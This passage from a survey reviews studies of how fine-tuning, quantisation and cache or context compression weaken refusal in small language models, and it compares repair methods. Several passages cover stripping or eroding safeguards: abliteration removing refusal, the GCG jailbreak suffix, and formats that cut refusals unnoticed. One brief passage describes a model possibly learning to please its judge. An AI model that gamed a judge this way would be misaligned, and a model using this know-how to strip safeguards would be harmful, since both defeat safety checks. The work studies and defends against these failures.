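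The researchers hand-picked a small, varied set of the better-documented models, then dropped two families, Gemma 3 1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Of the fourteen models left, two were the developers' own instruction-tuned releases, which served as references, and the other twelve were to be compared with them.

Each model received four scores from 0 to 100, based on fifteen public benchmarks. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't carry out, and the cyber score is the same measure for requests such as help breaking into a computer system. The third score is the percentage of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model answers, so excessive refusal lowers it. The fourth is accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Three language models judged every answer by majority vote.

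All the models ran with the same system prompt, which told them to refuse unsafe requests. This makes their scores comparable, but a model may behave differently with its maker's own settings.

The table shows how many points each model lost relative to its reference. A negative number means that it did better than the reference.

| Model and purpose | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests answered | General | Mean |
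|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B family** | | | | | |
| Base model before instruction tuning | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, conversation | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| APIGen-FC, calling software tools | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, calling software tools | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Abliterated, refusal removed | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
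| code-instruct, programming | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, general instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| CyberXP Agent, assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 | −3.7 |
| *Mean of eight* | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B family** | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder, programming | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| DynaGuard, guard model | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
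| hh_harmful, trained on harmful requests | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, calling software tools | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *Mean of four* | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

All twelve models lost general capability. The size of the loss is uncertain in the Llama family because the reference model scored only 16.9, which left little room for a drop. In the Qwen family, the main change was excessive refusal. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety but also answered far fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become more likely to refuse any request.

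The abliterated model lost only 1.9 points of safety, which is odd because its maker had set out to remove refusal. Either the removal largely failed or these benchmarks can't detect it well. The Llama reference model scored 55.8 on safety, so it already carried out about 44 per cent of the harmful requests. By this measure, it had much less refusal to lose than the larger models used in most fine-tuning experiments.

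### What the Llama average hides

On average, the eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety:

*(17.5 + 14.2 + 1.1 + 5.7 + 1.9 + 3.1 − 6.2 + 2.0) / 8 = 4.9*

Two models account for 31.7 of the 39.3 points in that sum. Without them, the average loss is about 1.3 points, and the cyber score goes from an average loss of 4.8 points to an average gain of 4.3.

The worst of the eight models is the base model from which Meta made the reference. It isn't a fine-tune of the reference and never had the reference's safety training. Han and Takahashi included it to see whether their repair would also help such a model.

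The second worst, Aegis-SFT-DPO, may not have had that training either. The audit also measured how far the weights in one middle layer of each model differ from the reference. The difference is 18.3 per cent for the base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but only 0.9 to 3.8 per cent for the other five. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct most likely started from the base model. If so, these two models score low because they had little tendency to refuse to begin with, not because fine-tuning weakened it. The remaining five models lost 0.9 points on average.

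Vikhr-Instruct was 6.2 points safer than the reference, an improvement that is also lost in the average, although its description mentions no safety work. The description of Aegis-SFT-DPO does mention safety, and its maker trained it on a content-safety dataset. A safety note in a model's description is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves.

The average also can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole. People who document their models may train them more carefully, which would make the audit's results look safer than is typical. However, the researchers deliberately included some models with refusal removed or with harmful training data, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

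The same researchers audited four derivatives each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. The average change in safety was again small, a gain of 1.4 points for the first family and a loss of 2.3 for the second. But LeetCoder, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming solutions, lost 13.3 points, and Sushi-Coder, the programming model in the Qwen3 1.7B family, lost almost as much. Both makers used LoRA, and neither model's description mentions safety. These two losses are the closest match to the accidental damage that researchers produce in the laboratory, so such damage does occur in public models, even though the average changes are small.

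### Strengthening refusal with one small update

The repair that Han and Takahashi propose is essentially abliteration in reverse. They compute the refusal direction in each block of layers of the original model and scale it to length 1, which gives the safety direction *v*. They then change the weight tables *W* that write into the internal state in that block:

*W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)*

A table's output changes from *h* to *h + λ(v·h)v*. If *h* has a component of 5 along *v*, a *λ* of 0.2, the setting for the small models, increases that component to 6 and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Setting *λ* to −1 would reduce the component to zero, which is what abliteration does.

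The change is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so an operator can attach it to a model and remove it again. It needs no training, and extracting the refusal direction from a small original model takes one or two minutes on a single data-centre GPU. The same file goes onto every derivative of a given original, even if fine-tuning has shifted the derivative's own refusal direction. The table shows the average change in points after the repair.

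| Family | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests answered | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, eight models | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, four models | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four models | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, four models | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

For the smallest models, the repair more than reversed the average safety loss, with only minor side effects. The trade-off was worse for the larger models. The 27-billion-parameter models refused noticeably more harmless requests and lost some capability, and the mean of their four scores fell by 0.4 points.

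The Llama 1B average again depends heavily on the same two models. Over all four scores, the base model gained 6.1 points and Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 6.5, while the other six gained 1.0 on average. Three of those six got worse, including Vikhr-Instruct, which was safer than the reference before the repair. Attaching the adapter to every derivative without testing would therefore make some of them worse.

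The repair's side effects depend heavily on how the direction is computed and applied. An older variant takes one direction from the middle of the network and applies it at full strength in every layer. It raised the Qwen3 1.7B family's cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models then answered only 4.6 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 26.3 per cent. The harmless prompts used to find the direction also matter. The standard set consists of sensitive-sounding requests and test questions, and with it the repair lowered the share of harmless requests that Vikhr-Instruct answered by 4.8 points. When the researchers used everyday Alpaca instructions instead, the repair raised that share by 1.2 points.

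The safety gains are also uncertain because all three judges gave the same label to only 22 per cent of answers. On a slightly smaller set of Llama 1B models, safety rose by 12.1 points according to one judge but fell by 0.1 points according to each of the other two. The prompts used to find the direction also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, although no prompt appeared in both sets. An operator whose users ask different kinds of questions may therefore see a smaller benefit.

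### Two older repairs on the same public models

Han and Takahashi also tried two earlier methods on the eight Llama 1B models. Each method's developers had tested it only on fine-tunes they made themselves.

RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights. Its user trains an unsafe version of the original on harmful examples, subtracts that version's weights from the original's, and adds part of the difference to the fine-tune:

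*θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5(θ_original − θ_unsafe)*

RESTA raised the safety score by 5.9 points, less than the newer adapter did. However, the models also answered 1.6 points more of the harmless requests, and the mean gain over all four scores was 2.3 points, the same as the adapter's. RESTA may therefore be the better choice for an operator who worries about excessive refusal, though its update changes all the weights and can't be shared as a tiny file.

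SafetyLock steers the model with fixed safety vectors, without changing its weights. It improved safety by 5.8 points, almost the same as RESTA, but the percentage of harmless requests answered fell from 30.0 to 16.2, and general capability fell from 7.3 to 1.1. Its developers had reported cutting harmful responses from about 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent on models trained with toxic data. On these public models, at the fixed strength the audit used, the side effects outweighed the benefit.

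### Medical, legal and financial models

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, also worked with other people's models. They took public medical, legal and financial fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and medical and financial ones of Gemma 2 9B. Their method, SPECTRA, strengthens the original model's refusal direction *r* in much the same way, but adds a filter:

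*W′ = W + α r(rᵀΠW)*

Here *Π* keeps only the part of a table's output that is most active when the fine-tuned model processes harmful requests. Harmless requests should produce little activity there, so the update should barely affect them.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with, before and after the repair. The first column uses 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The second uses GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request so that the model complies. The third uses harmful requests from the model's own field.

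| Model | Plain requests | GCG attack | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Four of the five models refused nearly all the plain requests even before the repair. That is much better than the Llama 3.1 models that researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca or Dolly, though the original models and the tests are different. The medical models were weak mainly in medicine, where they carried out between a fifth and a third of the harmful requests. An operator who tested a medical model only with general harmful requests would have missed this. SPECTRA more than halved the share of harmful medical requests they carried out, without using any medical safety data.

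The medical models' scores on two medical exams didn't change. The Gemma finance model, which gained the most safety, had the largest drop in performance, with its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions falling from 91 to 86 per cent. The rate of wrongful refusals on Alpaca instructions changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any model, but this is an easy test because few of those instructions touch on anything sensitive. Wrongful refusals are more likely when, for example, a nurse asks a repaired medical model about a lethal dose.

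An experiment on the Llama medical model supports taking the refusal direction from the original model rather than the fine-tuned one. Chhabra and colleagues tested both directions with a simpler version of the update that left out the filter. The original model's direction cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31 to 4 per cent, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it only to 25 per cent. But they chose the strength of the update and the size of the filter separately for each model. An ordinary user would have to repeat that search, which makes a repair without training less convenient.

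### Repairs tested only on researchers' own fine-tunes

Two other methods report better figures, but their main tests used fine-tunes that the researchers had made themselves, with known data and standard settings.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal states and scores each prompt for harmfulness. If the score is too high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

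Training such a network for every fine-tune would take a lot of computation, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates its weights. The user runs 50 prompts from the fine-tune's field through the model and averages the internal state at each layer. The hypernetwork turns these averages into a side network about 3 to 4 per cent of the model's size. Each original model needs its own hypernetwork, which must first be trained on many example fine-tunes.

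Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 22 datasets and tested the method on twelve of them, each time using a hypernetwork that had not been trained on that dataset. The Llama fine-tunes' average harmful compliance on the BeaverTails benchmark fell from 22.4 to 0.1 per cent, while their average task accuracy fell from 69.3 to 68.5. They also tested the repair from *Safety at One Shot*, which briefly trains the model on a single safety example. This reduced harmful compliance almost as much, to 0.7 per cent, but average task accuracy fell to 54.0. Accuracy fell sharply on some tasks and hardly changed on others, so a small business using that repair would need to check accuracy on its own task.

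As with any filter placed around an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can leave the side network out.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds the repair into quantisation, a compression step that many deployed models go through anyway. Some quantisation methods tune a few settings for each layer, such as how far to clip extreme weights, so that the layer's output stays close to what it was before compression. Q-realign does this only for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, it chooses settings that push the model's internal state further towards the harmful side of a probe's boundary, so that the model separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly. The probe is reused from the original model. The procedure takes less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

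In tests by Tan and colleagues, the repair cut average harmful compliance in Llama 2 7B from 37.3 to 7.6 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. That average covers five fine-tunes, four of which used training data that was between 5 and 20 per cent harmful. With clean Alpaca data, harmful compliance was only 3.07 per cent before the repair and 0.77 per cent after it. There is therefore good evidence that the method repairs damage from contaminated data, but the clean data did too little damage to show how well it works after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests also used 8 bits by default, whereas 4-bit formats are the most common on exposed servers. Rounding to 4 bits adds larger errors, so the 8-bit results may not carry over.

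### Reasoning models with little refusal to restore

Most of these repairs take their safety information from an original model that reliably refuses harmful requests, which some popular small models don't do. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had 549 derivatives in the Hugging Face census and is the second most common model in the daily scan of open Ollama servers. Its developer trained it to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

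*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this model and eight others on 1,200 harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark and 440 from SORRY-Bench. The table shows the percentage of unsafe final answers.

| Model | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 2.5–4.3 | 3.4–5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 10.8 | 5.7 |
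| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| VibeThinker 3B (reasoning) | 18.3 | 14.5 |
| VibeThinker 1.5B (reasoning) | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (reasoning) | 55.2 | 58.2 |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. An ordinary model of the same size did so for about a tenth or less, so small size alone can't be the cause. VibeThinker 3B has a much lower unsafe rate in the table, which counts only the answers it finished. It often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, and it produced a final answer to only 64 per cent of the AILuminate requests.

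These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent in the 0.6B model and from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent in the 1.7B model. The rate rose by only about 2 points in the 4B and 8B models, and the 8B increase could be chance. Reasoning mode therefore makes unsafe answers somewhat more common, but the effect is far too small to explain the gap between the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The rest of that gap probably comes from how developers trained those models.

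The proposed repair uses evolution strategies. At each step, the software makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their answers, and shifts the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. The update also pulls the weights back towards their starting values to preserve the model's existing knowledge. The score rewards both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Training includes a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, but testing does not.

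Training VibeThinker 3B on only 30 requests, half of them harmless, while pulling it towards its starting weights cut its rate of unsafe responses from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent. Its accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed, falling from 93.0 to 92.5 per cent. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The result comes from a single training run. The same judge model scored both the training and the test, so VibeThinker may partly have learned to produce answers that this particular judge scores well. The researchers had also used the test requests to check earlier versions of the method. The 30 requests are easy to collect, but the run generated 90,000 answers on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, which most hobbyists don't have access to. Latif and colleagues did not try the repair on either of the models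 that gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

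## Does a quantised copy refuse the same requests as the original?

Quantising a finished model involves no new training, so any change in what the copy refuses must come from rounding or from the software that runs it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviewed earlier research and concluded that training a model during quantisation tends to weaken its safety, while the results for quantising a finished model are inconclusive. The inconclusive results matter more to most users because quantising a finished model's weights is the most widely adopted approach, according to *Jagged Robustness* (2026).

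### How the common formats differ

Ollama and similar programs read GGUF files. The last letter (S, M or L) in the name of a GGUF level, such as Q4_K_M, shows how many extra bits the converter gives to the more sensitive tables of weights. With these extra bits and the scales included, a Q4_K_M file can average about 5 bits per weight. Calibration with sample text is optional.

AWQ and GPTQ, which people mostly use on graphics cards, always need sample text. Before rounding, AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be large, enlarges the weights that multiply them, and shrinks those inputs to compensate, so the weights that matter most lose less precision. GPTQ rounds a table of weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far.

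Two quantised files of the same size can contain very different errors. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared the errors that several methods made in the same weights, using a similarity score where 1 means two errors have the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity to plain rounding's errors was about 0.3 for GPTQ and about 0.1 for MXFP4, another 4-bit format.

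### Why refusal could suffer more than general ability

Most quantisation methods try to keep each layer's output close to what it was before. For a table of weights *W*, its rounded version *Q(W)* and sample inputs *X*, they minimise

*‖WX − Q(W)X‖²*

This sum treats every part of the output alike. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that it therefore gives no special protection to the behaviour that safety training added. Perplexity, the usual check on a quantised model, has the same weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, averaged over thousands of tokens, whereas a refusal can depend on a single token. If the original model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.51 and "Sure" a probability of 0.49, a tiny error can make "Sure" more likely while barely changing perplexity.

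Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose refusal depends on a few directions in the internal state, and let *α* be the strength of the signal in those directions divided by the average strength across all directions. Then

*signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall*

If *α* is 0.01, the same rounding noise is a hundred times larger relative to the refusal signal than relative to the whole state. Xu and colleagues chose values of 0.001 to 0.01 because these would explain the failures they saw, so the values make the explanation plausible but are not independent evidence for it.

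Neither argument predicts that a quantised model will refuse less often, because a small change can turn a borderline compliance into a refusal as easily as the reverse.

### An audit of 51 model-format pairs

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quantised copy that still writes well can be assumed to refuse as the original does. The audit compared 45 quantised copies of six models (1 to 7 billion parameters), including five copies in AWQ and six in GPTQ, with six high-precision baselines. Each version answered 735 ordinary prompts and 468 safety prompts.

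Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its text quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth copy narrowly missed the quality limit. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Text quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
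| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (just missed) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies became less safe without a drop in quality that would have revealed the problem. Both copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF copies did much better at higher precision. The largest change in refusal rate, as scored by the judge model, was 2.7 points at Q4_K_M, 8.2 at Q3_K_S, 16.4 at Q2_K, 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. Even so, one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the audit's combined safety checks.

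The quality column reports BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer and can miss serious damage. The Q3_K_S copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained a point on BERTScore, yet Patodiya found that the Ollama library's file for that model and quantisation level solved only 6 of 164 programming tasks. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama, so both may have tested the same file. The audit shows that text similarity can't replace a safety test, but a harder test of ability might have revealed problems in some of these copies.

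Rounding may also not be the only cause of the largest losses. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 1B appear to write 8 points better than the original, which rounding shouldn't cause. Kadadekar ran GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies in three different programs but compared all the copies of a model with a single baseline. If the programs formatted the conversation differently, that could have changed both quality and refusal. A separate high-precision baseline in each program would have ruled this out.

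All three losses above 50 points were in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter models lost at most 16 points. The Mistral results are less certain, because keyword matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one Mistral copy. The judge's labels look fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4's labels matched the judge's on 89.9 per cent of 11,470 answers, and all ten copies in the table kept their classification under the new labels.

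Kadadekar also looked for a quick way to spot copies that refuse less often. These copies tended to lose their stock refusal phrases and open their answers in more varied ways. An index built from four such features flagged all ten copies in the table and rated 23 of the 45 as low-risk. However, Kadadekar set the index's weights and thresholds on the same 45 copies. Computing the index also requires a copy's answers to harmful requests, and an operator who has those could simply count the refusals. On the same 45 copies, that count flagged eight of the ten.

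### Two models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya's November 2026 study covers fewer models but controls the comparison more tightly. It tested 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, made with Apple's MLX software. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but recorded them in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

In one setting, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued it. In the other, the model wrote the whole response to each of 400 requests worded to get past its refusals. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, from the 16-bit original to the 4-bit copy.

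| Setting | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model starts its own answer | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two changes were statistically significant, the 6.2-point rise for Qwen2.5 3B (from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent) and the 10.3-point fall for Llama 3.2 3B (from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent). The size of the Qwen rise is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of the answers by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 33. Many answers reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge model tended not to count these as harmful.

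The Llama copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2 per cent compared with 9.5 per cent for the original, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kaya hadn't planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. The refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

The 8-bit copies were a check on the method. They wrote different text from the original for most prompts, and between 3 and 10 per cent of the labels changed when the model was given the start of an answer. The changes went in both directions, so the overall rates stayed about the same. If a quantised copy answers one harmful request that the original refused, that is therefore very weak evidence that quantisation has made the model less likely to refuse.

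### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Rounding to 4 bits changes every weight a little. If refusal is simply fragile, any change of that size might shift it in the same direction. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error of each table,

*E = Q(W) − W*

and built altered 16-bit models from it. Some had the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and some had random noise of the same overall size. Another had the error reversed (*W − E*), and two more had half or double the error (*W + ½E* and *W + 2E*). Kaya built the full set only for the two cases with a significant shift. For Qwen3 4B, with the answer already started, Kaya tested four altered versions, and all of them stayed within 1.1 points of the original. The table shows the change in harmful compliance for each version, in percentage points.

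| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, answer already started | Llama 3.2 3B, own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled errors, mean of three | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random noise, mean of three | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

For Qwen, it's fairly clear that the direction of the shift depends on which weights change and in which direction. Shuffled errors and random noise produced almost no average shift, even though they changed the weights by as much as the real error. The shift grew with the real error and changed sign when Kaya reversed the error. The reversed copy's shift isn't statistically significant, but the difference between it and the actual 4-bit copy's shift is.

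The evidence for Llama is more mixed. Llama follows the same pattern when the error is reversed, halved or doubled, but the three shuffled versions produced, on average, nearly half the real copy's shift in compliance. Two of them lowered compliance by 6 and 7 points, and one of the random-noise versions raised it by 6.5. The real copy's shift was 9 points lower than the average of all six controls, so the particular error still matters. But some of the shift may be a more general response to errors with that spread of sizes, and six controls are too few to tell.

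### Why bits and perplexity are poor guides

The number of bits per weight didn't predict how compliance changed in these tests, which is what we would expect if the pattern of the error decides the outcome. Llama 3.2 3B complied 10.3 points less often after plain 4-bit rounding, but AWQ, with the same number of bits per weight, left its compliance roughly unchanged. Two formats at 5 bits per weight also had different effects on Qwen2.5 3B. A finer-grained version of plain rounding raised compliance by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M produced no significant change.

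Measures of text prediction were no better at indicating whether quantisation had changed a model's compliance. MXFP4 made Qwen2.5 3B considerably worse at predicting text than plain rounding did, yet it didn't change compliance in the setting where plain rounding raised it. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error to Llama, the model predicted text almost as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often. Kadadekar found that every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

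Internal measurements didn't show which copies were affected either. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal direction stayed close to the original's (similarity above 0.97), even when a copy refused far fewer requests. Kaya found that the real quantisation error moved the internal state along this direction, as expected, but so did errors in copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

The two studies' results differ most for AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's audit, both formats cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusals by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different software to make and run the copies, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kaya compared copies made with the same software as the baseline, which makes the smaller effects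 easier to attribute to rounding. The 60-point losses need to be replicated with matched software before anyone treats them as typical of these formats.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested another common 4-bit format, NF4, on six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using 313 harmful requests. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers stayed level or fell slightly in every model. In Qwen3 8B, it fell from 6.7 to 5.4 per cent, and refusals rose from 75.4 to 78.9 per cent. The paper nevertheless describes growing compliance as the main vulnerability of quantised models. That conclusion is based on words the researchers decoded from the models' internal states, and the models' answers don't support it.

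Both main studies found that refusals changed little at Q4_K_M and at 8 bits. This is good news for people who run models at home, since Q4_K_M is the most common format on exposed Ollama servers, but it isn't a guarantee. Kaya tested Q4_K_M on only two models, without calibration, and 12 to 16 per cent of individual labels still changed. Below 4 bits, a quantised copy is more likely to refuse less often than the original.

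### Compressing the running system

An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and compress what the model stores while it runs. For each token in a conversation, every layer saves two lists of numbers, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this key-value cache can take up more memory than anything else. Many server programs can store it in fewer bits.

Xu and colleagues measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance in the quantised copy, using eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. On 520 harmful requests with a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3 per cent. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. Large size didn't prevent such losses, as Qwen2.5 72B lost 98.4 per cent at 2 bits.

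Any routine check would have caught the failure in Qwen2.5 7B, whose perplexity was already about 1,800 times its normal value at 6 bits. Mistral 7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. However, the measure does not count requests that the compressed system newly refuses, so it can overstate the net change. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5 9B had largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2 per cent of safe ones, up from 2 per cent.

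The effect also appears with settings that operators use. The server program vLLM offers two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals with the coarser format and 7.1 per cent with the more precise one. It lost only 0.2 per cent with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the risk.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to using one scale for numbers of very different sizes. Suppose the values at one position in the keys range over 100 units and those at another range over 1 unit. Four bits give 15 steps, so a shared scale has steps of about 6.7, and every value at the second position may round to the same number. If refusal depends on differences between those values, that information is lost. A separate scale would give the second position steps of about 0.07.

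They turned this into a test. They compress only the most sensitive layer, first with a shared scale and then with separate ones, and compute

*recovery = 1 − refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale*

Separate scales prevented all the losses in that layer in Gemma 2 9B, but only reduced them from 68.8 to about 31 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. This suggests that Qwen's refusal signal partly overlaps with the largest numbers. The choice of repair depends on this result and the number of sensitive layers. The table shows the percentage of refusals lost before and after the repair.

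| Model | Cache bits | Before | After | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3 | 1.9 | First two layers kept at 16 bits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8 | 2.7 | One scale per 64 positions |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6 | 7.6 | One scale per 64 positions |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8 | 6.9 | First fifteen layers kept at 16 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2 | 7.3 | One scale per 64 positions |

The choice of repair matters. Using one scale per 64 positions still left Qwen2.5 7B with losses of 88.2 per cent, and keeping the first two layers at 16 bits hardly helped Gemma. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card. Most repairs increase the cache's memory use by 3 to 7 per cent, but the one for Phi-3.5-mini increases it by 47 per cent, which cancels much of the memory saved by quantisation.

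In context compression, a separate network called an encoder turns a long passage into a small set of vectors, which the model reads instead of the text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Encoder | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
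| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2 | 36.5 |

Nguyen and Lin deliberately made this a stress test by compressing the whole request. In ordinary use, the encoder compresses a long document and leaves the user's question as text. The judge also sorted answers only as refusals or non-refusals, so a confused answer to a garbled request would have counted as a lost refusal. But the model's internal states suggest that the loss is real. With ICAE, compressed harmful requests no longer activated the refusal direction, and their readings on it resembled those of requests that the model doesn't refuse. Developers train these encoders to preserve what a text means, and that training doesn't reward them for preserving what makes the model refuse.

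Nguyen and Lin reversed much of the damage by editing the compressed vectors. They compressed each training prompt with and without a note that it violated safety guidelines, and averaged the differences across prompts. A small classifier estimates how harmful each vector is, and the system adds the average difference in proportion to that estimate. At the strongest setting, Mistral 7B v0.2's refusals on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 16.5 to 57.5 per cent, the same rate as without compression. Refusals of safe requests stayed near zero. The method needs a fixed number of vectors, so it doesn't work with ARC.

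### New bias at 3 bits

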